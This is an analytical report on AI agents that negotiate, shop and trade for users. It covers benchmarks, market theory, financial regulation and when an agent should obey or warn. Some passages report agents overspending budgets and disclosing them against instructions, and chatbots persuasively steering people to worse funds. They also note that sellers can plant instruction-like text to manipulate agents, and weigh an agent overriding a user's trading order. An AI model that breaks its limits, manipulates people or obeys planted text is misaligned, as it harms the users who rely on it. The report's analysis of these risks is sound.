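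Conversation helped agents find what the customer wanted. Even with imperfect search, most commercial models did better than a rule that bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for amenities such as outdoor seating. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Asking about outdoor seating saves the user from a useless purchase, but it doesn't require haggling. The agent can ask first and then apply a fixed rule to the price.

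### Bargaining with another agent

If only one seller has the item, the agent has to bargain or accept the quoted price. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which models run an online business for a year, measured how much they gained by bargaining with suppliers. Accepting the opening quote scored 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 the lowest, 0.596. If a score of 1 means paying the supplier's lowest acceptable price, Opus closed about 62% of the gap between the opening quote and that price, and Kimi about 19%. With a supplier who quotes $100 but would accept $80, Opus would pay about $88 and Kimi about $96.

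All 18 models therefore did better than an agent that accepts every first quote. But the simulated suppliers followed set patterns and had room to lower their prices, which a real supplier may not have. The agents also bought relatively little from the toughest suppliers, who made up 11% of the honest suppliers but received only 5% of the spending.

A seller's agent can exploit a buyer's mistakes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. When DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the user paid about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the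 discount rose to 17.4% and the seller's income fell by 14%. The seller's profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because its costs stayed the same.

Some buyers broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 12% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6%, and GPT-4.1 in 2%. With large budgets, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, which the instructions said to avoid.

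Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower at the largest budgets than at the smallest. Part of this gap is automatic, since a buyer with a small budget can buy only at a large discount. Still, a user willing to pay $1,200 for a laptop that shops sell for $1,000 should give the agent a limit of $1,000. The payment software should enforce that limit so that the agent can't decide to exceed it.

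Most of those models are now old, but Liang and Xu found similar failures among the weaker of nine more recent models. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The agents had the formulas for their own profits, so they could have caught these contracts with a simple calculation before signing.

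The agents also took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Liang and Xu calculate that this delay would waste 21–34% of the possible gains, but only under their assumptions about how much is lost with each round. If two agents can exchange offers in seconds, they may lose almost nothing from an extra round.

A generally stronger model didn't always get the larger share. When identical models bargained with each other, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' best models, Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller and kept 27% of the gains. A user who chooses an agent by its general reputation could therefore end up with a poor bargainer.

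The split also changed when agents could only exchange numerical offers and not talk. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%, while the split for two of Google's models shifted towards sellers. Some agents may do better with a fixed form for offers than with a conversation.

### Would the user notice a weaker agent?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and employees then exchanged the goods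 from that market.

An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid roughly 12% more. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers choose the more expensive one, but it assigned the agents at random. The price estimates are still less certain than random assignment would suggest, because the agents chose which deals to make.

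Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after controlling for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This may not hold elsewhere. Liang and Xu cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which an agent's written strategy was one of the main causes of its success.

The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose Opus for a statistically significant result, so the survey could have missed a real preference. People may also have had good reasons to prefer a Haiku result, such as getting an item they liked more.

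Even so, these employees saw the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary user sees one price and doesn't know what another agent would have paid. For a standard product, the user can compare that price with posted offers, but for a used bike or a custom repair, there may be no similar offers to compare.

A company that buys often can test whether negotiation or a tender gets lower prices. It could assign 400 similar purchases at random, half to a negotiating agent and half to a tender. If prices vary by about 10% for other reasons, a true difference of 2% would have roughly an even chance of being statistically significant. A household that buys a car every eight years will never collect that much evidence, though a 2% difference on a $30,000 car is $600.

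## Which is easier for an opponent to exploit, a fixed rule or an adaptive agent?

A fixed rule is easier to predict, but an opponent can sometimes teach an adaptive agent to pay more than an item is worth. A firm spending limit prevents that mistake, although a seller who learns the limit can charge the full amount. A rule that requires a purchase on a set date offers no such protection. Traders have long made money by buying ahead of index funds, which follow rules of this kind.

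### What uninformed traders pay

Even an agent that nobody is targeting loses money through adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed parties to trade with it mainly when the trade is bad for it. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) model a dealer who posts one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. Some customers know more than the dealer, but the dealer can't tell which ones.

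Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110. One customer in five knows which, and the other four buy or sell at random. The dealer can then work out the selling price:

1. If the share is worth $110, all informed customers and half of the others buy, so the chance that the next customer buys is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
2. If it is worth $90, only uninformed customers buy, and the chance is 0.4.
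3. A purchase therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%.
4. The dealer breaks even by selling at 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. By the same reasoning, the dealer buys at $98.

Out of ten buyers, two are informed on average, and each gains $8. The other eight each pay $2 too much, which exactly covers the dealer's loss to the informed buyers. An uninformed agent that buys and later sells loses $4 on average, even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit. If four in ten customers were informed, the agent would lose $8 on average.

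Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed traders need not have secret information and may just be better at interpreting public news. An agent that reads the news carefully can therefore still be an uninformed customer if other traders read it better, and its losses will grow as they improve.

### Why a willing opponent is a warning

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, go further and prove that, under certain conditions, private information can't lead to any trade at all. Their no-trade theorem makes four assumptions:

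- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Earlier trading has already used up every gain from sharing risks or meeting different needs.
- The traders agree on how to interpret new information, even if they started with different opinions.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone accepts it. Everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

No trade can then make anyone expect to be better off. If all the traders strictly dislike risk, they don't trade.

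Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a $1 bet. The first trader wins if an event happens and the second wins if it doesn't. There are five possible signals, and the table shows the probability of each combination.

| Signal | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first trader can't tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. The first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4, and the second knows only that it is 2 or 3. Each puts their chance of winning at two-thirds, so both accept if they reason no further.

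But the second trader would refuse after signal 1, when the event is very likely. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for the first trader. The first trader should therefore refuse after seeing "1 or 2", and the second should likewise refuse after seeing "4 or 5". Then when the first trader sees "3 or 4", the second will accept only if the signal is 3. The chances are even at that signal, so the bet is worth nothing to either trader, although it looked favourable to both.

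Real markets break these assumptions all the time. Some traders are overconfident, and others sell shares to pay for a house or to restore a 60/40 split between stocks and bonds. An agent that trades for practical reasons like these can still benefit its user. But if it buys a share only because it looks cheap, it needs some reason to believe the seller is mistaken or has a practical need to sell.

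### Buying before the index funds do

Index funds rarely lose much to better-informed traders because they rarely trade, but anyone can predict some of their trades. When S&P announces that a company will join the S&P 500, funds that track the index have to buy its shares. Other traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

Greenwood and Sammon (2024), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, measured how far such shares moved relative to the index.

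| Period | Shares added to the S&P 500 | Shares removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.4% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | below +1% | −0.6% |

The last row is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pedersen cited Antti Petajisto's estimate of 21–28 basis points a year for S&P 500 funds, which reflects the earlier, larger price jumps. If the cost has shrunk in proportion to the jump, it is now below 4 basis points a year.

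The effect shrank even though index funds grew. One reason is that more than 70% of new members now move up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell while S&P 500 funds buy. In the 2010s, shares that moved up lost 1.8%, while those that joined from outside still gained 5.4%. Greenwood and Sammon also found that a purchase of a given size moves the price only about a twentieth as much as it once did. Banks and other investors have learned to prepare for index changes and compete to supply the shares. Traders can still predict the rule, but competition among them has made it cheaper to follow.

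### Hiding the trades

Funds can reduce the remaining cost by trading less predictably. Sida Li studied 732 American exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* Of these, 56% followed public indices and made the announced changes at the closing price on the day they took effect. Prices moved against these funds by an average of 67 basis points in the five days before the trade, and about 20 basis points of that move reversed within the next 20 days.

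Another 7% of funds hid when they traded and spread their purchases over about ten days. Li matched 16 of them with funds that tracked the same index but traded on the announced day. The secretive funds saved 34 basis points per trade, or 7.3 basis points a year, but their returns no longer matched the index exactly. The remaining 37% of funds designed their own indices, so outsiders couldn't see in advance what the funds would buy. These funds saved 30 basis points per trade.

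*On the hidden costs of passive investing* (Tasitsiomi, 2025) estimates a much higher cost, hundreds of basis points, for waiting until the close instead of buying gradually. This cost applies only to the shares that enter the index. If they make up 1% of the fund and cost 3% too much, the fund's investors lose 3 basis points. *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns* (Gordon) reports the industry's objection that Li overlooked ways fund managers keep these costs down. However, Li's data on holdings show that 93% of the funds completed each change within a single day.

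Theory doesn't settle whether a fund should hide its trades. Li contrasts two models. In Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer's model, announcing a trade shows that the trader has no private information, which attracts better prices. In Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen's model, other traders use the announcement to trade first. The S&P 500's recent record fits the first model, while the savings of the secretive funds Li studied fit the second. Announcing a trade probably works best when many competing traders have time to prepare for it.

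Before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, Nasdaq and other index companies changed their rules to let it into their indexes faster. 赵 reports in *拉高股价？SpaceX上市15天后，预计指数基金将持有30%流通股！* (in Chinese) that the forecasting company Intropic expected passive investors to hold about 30% of the tradable shares after 15 trading days, compared with about 4% under the old rules. Sammon and Chris Murray had found that earlier companies given fast entry beat the market by about 5 percentage points before they joined an index, then lost that lead within three weeks.

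*How Hedge Funds Made Billions From Forced Buying of SpaceX Shares* (International Business Times, 2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq 100 had to buy about $4.3 billion of SpaceX shares. To make even $1 billion from those purchases, hedge funds would have had to sell at about 30% more than they paid. The "billions" in the headline must therefore include gains from selling to funds that track other indices, or gains that had little to do with forced buying.

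These totals make the cost to an index investor look much larger than it is. If a fund puts 1% of its money into a new company and pays 5% too much, its investors lose 5 basis points once. An agent can reduce that loss without forecasting anything by choosing an index that adds new companies more slowly or a fund that spreads its trades over time.

### Sellers that learn the limit

Suppose an office's agent buys a toner cartridge every month and accepts any price up to $40. A seller that starts at $34 and adds $1 a month will discover the limit when the agent refuses to pay $41. From then on, the seller can charge $40 every time. The office loses the lower prices it used to get but never pays more than its limit.

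The same can happen to an agent that bids its true value in repeated auctions. A company may be the only bidder for ads on searches for its own name but still face a minimum price that the search engine sets from its past bids. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) mentions anecdotal evidence that minimum prices in such auctions change over time. If a click is worth $5 to the company and it bids $5 every day, the search engine can gradually raise the minimum to $4.99.

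An agent can protect itself by basing its limit on rival offers. If the office buys from whichever of three shops is cheapest this month, a seller who knows the rule learns only that it has to beat the other two. This works as long as the shops don't coordinate their prices.

### Teaching a learning agent to overpay

Braverman and colleagues prove that many standard learning methods, which they call "mean-based", don't make an agent safer than a fixed rule, even though an adaptive agent can stop paying when prices rise. A mean-based method adds up what each possible bid would have earned so far and almost always chooses the bid with the highest total. More exactly, if one bid's total is more than γT behind another's after any of the T rounds, the method chooses the trailing bid with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as T grows.

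Here is their example with dollar amounts. An agent bids for 600 advertising slots, one at a time. A slot is worth $25 half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. The agent knows each slot's value before it bids and keeps a separate total for each value. A seller who charges the same price throughout can earn at most $15,000 on average, for example by charging $25 for every slot.

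The seller instead lets the agent bid either $0, which never wins, or $100, which always wins. The first 300 slots are free to an agent that bids $100. The last 300 cost $100 each. The agent responds as follows:

- **Slots worth $100:** The agent gains $100 on each free slot and breaks even on the rest, so it keeps buying.
- **Slots worth $50:** It gains $50 on each free slot and then loses $50 on each paid one. Its total stays above zero until the very end, so it keeps buying.
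- **Slots worth $25:** It gains $25 on each free slot and then loses $75 on each paid one. Its total reaches zero around slot 400, and it stops.

The agent pays $10,000 for all the slots from 301 to 400 and another $10,000 for about half of the last 200. The seller earns $20,000 instead of $15,000. The agent gains $7,500, half of what it would have gained at a fixed price of $25.

With more possible bids and carefully timed free and expensive periods, the seller can take almost the full $30,000 the slots are worth. The same plan works whatever the buyer's values are, so the seller doesn't need to know them. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several learning buyers.

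These methods guarantee "no regret", meaning that over many rounds the agent's average result is at least about as good as that of the best single bid in hindsight. The agent in the example meets this guarantee even though it ends with nothing on slots worth $50, because always bidding $0 or always bidding $100 would also have left it with nothing. The guarantee doesn't compare the agent with a buyer who took the free slots and then left.

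Braverman and colleagues call their auction "unnatural", and real sellers rarely give away half of what they sell, but introductory offers followed by price rises work in a similar way. The researchers also cite a study of Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. Such bids don't prove that the advertisers used the vulnerable kind of no-regret learning, and the result isn't direct evidence about language models, which may react differently to a price rise.

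### Two ways to resist

The simplest defence is never to bid more than the slot is worth. The seller can then no longer tempt the agent into bidding $100 for a $25 slot, but it can still profit from the agent's slowness to change its bids. Suppose winners pay their bids, and the seller accepts only bids of $50 or more for the first 200 slots, then accepts $25 as well. On slots worth $100, the agent keeps bidding $50 to the end because that bid built up an early lead. The seller earns $17,500, and Braverman and colleagues' formula implies that no other plan could earn more from this agent.

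The other defence is for the agent to compare its results on slots worth $50 with what it would have earned by following its own policy for less valuable slots. It would then find that its policy for $25 slots, which stopped buying at slot 400, would have left it better off. Braverman and colleagues prove that if an agent makes this comparison for every lower value, no seller can earn appreciably more from it than by charging the best fixed price, which here would bring in $15,000.

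When the price jumps to $100, the agent doesn't know whether the new price will last. Someone who has read the example can see that the agent should stop, but an agent that dropped a good supplier after every bad week would lose money in other ways.

A seller can also manipulate a language model through written messages, by exaggerating demand, inventing a deadline or including text that looks like an instruction from the user. A fixed rule that uses only the price and delivery date has a clear advantage here because persuasive messages can't affect it. Sellers can also exploit a model's unintended habits, such as taking the first offer.

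### Policies with a guaranteed worst case

Game theory offers a compromise between following an obvious rule and trying to outguess an opponent, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible result is best. In a second-price auction with independent minimum prices, bidding one's true value is such a policy and sacrifices no profit. In other markets, the agent may have to randomise its actions.

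Suppose an agent has to place a large order every week, in the morning or the afternoon. A rival can prepare to trade ahead of it in only one of those periods. If the rival guesses correctly, the agent pays an extra $60 in the morning or $120 in the afternoon, when fewer people trade. Otherwise, it pays nothing extra.

An agent that always trades in the morning will pay $60 a week once the rival notices. If it trades in the morning with probability p, its average weekly cost in dollars is 60p against a rival that waits in the morning and 120 × (1 − p) against one that waits in the afternoon. The two costs are equal when p is 2/3, and the agent then pays an average of $40 a week whatever the rival does. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the rival unless it can also predict each week's choice.

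The guarantee is expensive against a weak opponent. If the rival waits every morning out of habit, randomising costs the agent $40 a week, when it could pay nothing by trading in the afternoon. But if the agent switches to afternoons and the rival notices, the cost rises to $120.

The agent can also take a smaller risk. If it trades in the morning half of the time, it pays $30 against the habitual rival and at most $60 against any other. Compared with the safe policy, it saves $10 if it has judged the rival correctly and loses up to $20 if it hasn't, so it should leave the safe policy only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will keep waiting in the morning.

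### When many agents act alike

Copies of one model can drive up prices for one another, as in the rush into FEET. A shared model is also easier for an opponent to study than a private one, because the opponent can pay for access to it, give it the same news and see what it would buy.

Public rules can cause crowding too. Intropic warned of a possible feedback loop in SpaceX shares. How much index funds must buy depends on the company's market value on a particular day. Traders who buy early raise that value, which increases the forced purchases they are betting on. Hedge funds often make these trades with borrowed money, according to International Business Times, so a surprise could force many of them to sell at once.

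Glosten and Milgrom's model suggests that crowding by a shared model can be worse than crowding by a public rule. Suppose six copies of an uninformed agent buy the share worth either $90 or $110, one after another. The dealer treats each purchase as separate evidence that the share is worth $110, so each one multiplies the odds of $110 by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The first copy pays $102. By the sixth purchase the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the price is $108.39, although the share is still worth only $100 on average.

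The dealer would have no reason to raise the price if it knew that all six orders came from the same uninformed model. Index funds can get this benefit by announcing their trades, because everyone knows that they buy for mechanical reasons. Agents that trade on their own judgment can't credibly claim to buy for mechanical reasons. If the copies chose their trading times independently at random, their orders would be spread out, but they would still be buying the same share.

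## What does acting in the user's interest require when the user wants to trade?

Suppose a user puts $10,000 into a trading account and tells an agent, "Beat the S&P 500 for me." The agent will probably fail. Wang's agents had an average alpha of −2.3% a year, and paying an expensive model to decide once a day costs about 1.2% of an account this size, so the attempt might cost the user about $350 a year. The agent should tell the user this before it trades. If the user still wants to go ahead and can afford to lose the money, the agent should do as they ask. A user who says only "make my savings grow" hasn't asked for trading, and the agent should stay with the default policy.

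### Obey, warn or keep to the default?

One reason for the agent to simply obey is that the money is the user's. The agent often doesn't know what else the user owns, how they would cope with a loss or why they want to trade. A model that overrates its judgment of shares may also overrate its judgment of people. Nobody can rely on an agent that decides for itself which orders to carry out. Any loss also falls on the user, who chose the risk, and trading from a separate account can limit the loss to the money they put in it.

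Some people trade because they enjoy it, and many hobbies cost more than $350 a year. Judging these users by their returns alone would ignore that enjoyment. But much of it probably comes from choosing the shares, and an agent that trades overnight makes those choices while the user still pays for the trading. Someone who trades for fun may therefore prefer an agent that does the research and lets them decide. Enjoyment doesn't excuse every loss, though. If a user doubles the deposit after each bad week or trades with the rent money, the hobby is starting to look like a gambling problem.

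Obeying a user does little for their freedom if they misunderstand what they are choosing. An agent can carry out the order "Buy $200 of Ford stock" exactly, but "Beat the S&P 500" is a goal, and a user who sets it presumably believes the agent has a way to reach it. If the agent has none and trades anyway, it follows the user's instruction without serving their purpose.

There is a case for warning the user and then obeying the instruction to trade. A warning that trading is risky is more useful if it includes rough figures. Suppose the agent expects to trail the index by 3.5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the yearly gap. If the gap follows a bell curve and each year is independent, the user has about a 36% chance of being ahead of the index after one year and 13% after ten. Someone might sensibly accept those odds with $2,000 but not with their pension.

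People often click past warnings, though. An agent that keeps to the default unless the user insists also protects people who never read them. It would put the $10,000 into an index fund, explain why, and start trading if the user asked again. Most people who want a higher return probably don't care whether it comes from trading, and those who are keen to trade only have to repeat the request.

A user who opens an account for a trading agent and tells it to trade has made a clear choice, so an agent that buys an index fund instead has disobeyed, even if it explains itself afterwards. It would do better to ask the user before it invests anything. Once the user has heard the odds and chosen an amount, further objections would only get in their way. The agent should raise the subject again if something important changes, for example if the user wants to borrow money or add their retirement savings.

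### What the law expects of people who handle money

Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a fiduciary and must serve the client's best interest. The duty of care requires the adviser to understand the client's situation, give advice that suits it and, in an ongoing relationship, monitor the account. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests first and requires them to disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If a client wanted to day-trade a retirement account, a careful adviser would explain why it was a bad idea. The client can agree to narrow the adviser's job but can't waive the fiduciary duty entirely.

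Brokers have a narrower duty under Regulation Best Interest, which took effect in June 2020 and requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. The broker must consider costs, and a series of recommended trades must not be excessive for that customer, even if each trade is acceptable on its own. As a rough guide, regulators have treated buying more than six times the account's value in a year as a sign of excessive trading. The busiest agents in Zhu and colleagues' Chinese test traded far more than that.

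But the regulation covers only recommendations. A customer who picks shares without advice can trade as often as they like, and the broker doesn't have to ask whether the trading is good for them.

Under European Union rules, if a customer wants to buy a complex product such as an option without advice, the broker must check that they know enough to understand the risks. If they don't, the broker must warn them but may then carry out the order. Brokers can usually skip this check for ordinary listed shares. Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU.

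Trustees, who invest for someone else, face a stricter test. Under the prudent investor rule, which nearly all American states have adopted, a court looks at the whole portfolio and at what the trustee knew at the time, so a loss on one share doesn't prove a breach. The trustee must normally diversify and keep costs reasonable. Under the American Law Institute's guidance on the rule, a trustee who chooses a strategy with substantial extra costs must realistically expect extra returns from it. An agent that chose such a strategy without evidence that it could earn those returns would fail that test.

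However, the person who sets up a trust can relax the rule, and an agent's user usually owns the money and can accept the risk. The trustee's standard fits better when the money belongs to someone else, as when a parent's agent invests a child's savings.

Many employers enrol new staff in a pension automatically and put their contributions into a default fund, but staff can switch funds or opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that introduced this system. Participation rose from less than half of new employees to 86%. Many participants kept both the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund.

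That fund was a money-market fund, which behaves much like cash and is a poor choice for a young saver. Few employees hired under the old system had chosen that combination. Savers may therefore stay in a default because it takes the least effort, so their staying doesn't prove that the default suits them.

When Sweden introduced a new pension system in 2000, an advertising campaign urged people to pick their own funds, and about two-thirds did. According to Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler's *Design Choices in Privatized Social-Security Systems* (2004), the portfolios savers chose charged an average of 0.77% a year, compared with 0.17% for the default fund. Over three years, those portfolios lost about 40%, while the default lost about 30%. Three years of falling markets are weak evidence about long-run returns, but savers pay the higher fees every year. By 2003, after the campaign had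 faded, more than 90% of new savers ended up in the default.

If most users keep an agent's default setting, that setting will largely determine what they own. A broker that makes trading the default is then choosing for most of its users, even if every user can change it.

### Is an agent's pick a recommendation?

Regulation Best Interest applies when a human broker picks a share for a customer, but not when the customer picks it. Robinhood treats an agent's picks as the customer's own. According to Roberts, the company compares them to what customers might learn by asking the internet or a friend.

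The comparison works fairly well for an agent that a customer built elsewhere and connected to an account. It is weaker for Robinhood Agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies data and lets the agent place orders from the Robinhood app. A friend paid to manage people's share portfolios would usually have to register as an investment adviser.

In June 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and other House Democrats asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to say who is responsible. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published, contains 13 questions. Several concern the duties that a human adviser or broker would owe:

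- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Will agents, or the companies that provide them, have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts?
- Has the SEC required any safeguards, such as limits on order size or records of each transaction?

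The letter points out that a customer who loses money on an unsuitable strategy could find that neither the broker nor the model's developer accepts responsibility. Brokers' disclaimers warn that agents may make errors or misread instructions, and say that brokers neither supervise the agents nor guarantee that their output is suitable. Developers have operated largely outside securities regulation.

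The Democrats asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC does not appear to have published any by early December.

SEC Chairman Atkins had already said, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. He also said that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, though he was speaking for himself and not for the agency. Firms' responsibility for the tools they deploy seems to cover an agent that a broker offers in its own app, but it is less clear whether a broker "deploys" an agent that the customer brings.

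Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists several risks of AI agents. These include acting beyond the authority a user gave them, lacking specialist knowledge, and harming investors because their reward was badly designed. For example, an agent rewarded for trading volume would probably trade too much.

The post creates no new rules. Ruppert says the existing rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when brokers use AI. But the post mainly describes agents that brokers use in their own businesses, so it doesn't settle whether a customer's agent gives advice.

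### Who earns more when the agent trades?

Robinhood charges no commission on ordinary share trades. It earns money from the trading firms to which it sends customers' orders, and from interest when customers borrow, so it earns less from a customer who buys an index fund and holds it than from one who trades every day. Roberts quoted its chief executive as saying that the company was making Robinhood "the best place in the world for active traders".

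Model providers earn more when an agent calls the model more often, and companies that sell data feeds by the month also have a reason to prefer active users.

These incentives don't prove that any company has designed its agent to trade too much, and customers who lose money may leave. But a company that wanted to steer its customers would probably succeed. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

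People followed the chatbot just as much when Greubel and colleagues presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. This matters because both advisers and brokers rely heavily on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. Choosing between two virtual funds in an online experiment is simpler than managing one's savings, but that should also have made the better fund easier to recognise.

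In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter remedy that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their predictive software. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Foster and the other Democrats asked it to take up the issue again.

Changing how the companies are paid would remove some of the conflict. With a flat monthly fee, neither the broker nor the model provider would gain from an extra trade, but the provider would save money by letting the agent think too little. A fee based on account size would reward growth but also discourage the agent from telling a user to withdraw $5,000 and pay off a credit card.

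### Do AI assistants lead people to trade more?

The best evidence so far suggests that they can do the opposite. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied American investors on Mezzi, a wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link each investor's questions and the assistant's answers to the investor's later trades and holdings. According to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), the data also cover accounts that investors had linked from other institutions, so they would show both a purchase at one broker and a sale at another.

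Baldinger estimated that using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual shares by 7.6 percentage points. Investors started using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare how their portfolios changed after adoption with how the portfolios of investors who weren't yet using it changed over the same period. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences.

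Baldinger also estimated how much return investors were giving up by diversifying badly. This "return loss" compares a portfolio with a well-diversified one that carries the same risk:

return loss = Sharpe ratio of the diversified portfolio × volatility of the investor's portfolio − expected return of the investor's portfolio above cash

Suppose the diversified portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and an investor instead holds five shares with a combined volatility of 27%. Scaled to the same volatility, the diversified portfolio would have an expected return of 0.4 × 27%, or 10.8%, above cash. If the five shares have an expected return of 8% above cash, the return loss is 2.8 percentage points a year.

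The assistant reduced return loss by an average of 43 basis points, or $430 a year on $100,000. For the less diversified portfolios, the reduction was 101 basis points. These are estimates of expected returns, so they don't show that the investors have already earned more.

The method controls for fixed differences between investors and for market movements that affect everyone. It can't fully rule out that people turned to the assistant just when they had decided to tidy up their portfolios. Customers of a wealth-management platform may also be more open to index funds than people who open an account for a trading agent. The assistant gave advice, but the investors made the decisions. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor without a financial interest. Gupta, who supervised the research, considers it the first to connect such conversations to real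 trades.

Older automated advice services had a similar effect. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites a study by Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus, who found that such services improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for investors who had been poorly diversified.

But a model's advice depends heavily on the question. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead people to hold more diversified share funds, reduce their share holdings with age and keep larger savings buffers. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* asked models including GPT-5.2 for a portfolio of shares that would beat an index over the next year, and they responded with undiversified portfolios. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore decide whether the same model recommends diversified funds or an undiversified portfolio.

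Users can push a model in the same way. In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots can make it easier for people to start investing in shares, but also that people can prompt them to confirm what they want to believe. Asking "Why will Tesla double?" encourages the model to list reasons that it will. If an agent buys Tesla because of that list, it is relying only on the user's own opinion, and the user pays a fee for the trade.

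Even a sensible default needs facts about the user, and models sometimes use the wrong ones. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended different amounts of shares to men and women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, but one-third remained when the prompts were identical except for the gender label. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found no gender discrimination when 32 models advised 64 invented investors. They judged the advice generally suitable, though some models showed signs of home bias, a preference for shares from the investor's own country.

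### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, treats faithfulness to human intent as one of five core values. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should bring up relevant facts and overlooked consequences, and help the user think. But it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

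OpenAI gives the example of a user who may regret sending an angry email. A model can point this out but shouldn't assume the user has changed their mind. Similarly, an agent may tell its user that they will probably regret trading, but it may not quietly buy an index fund with the money instead. Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people and then let them make their own mistakes.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies this by the value the company places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom. OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, even when some people would disagree with the result.

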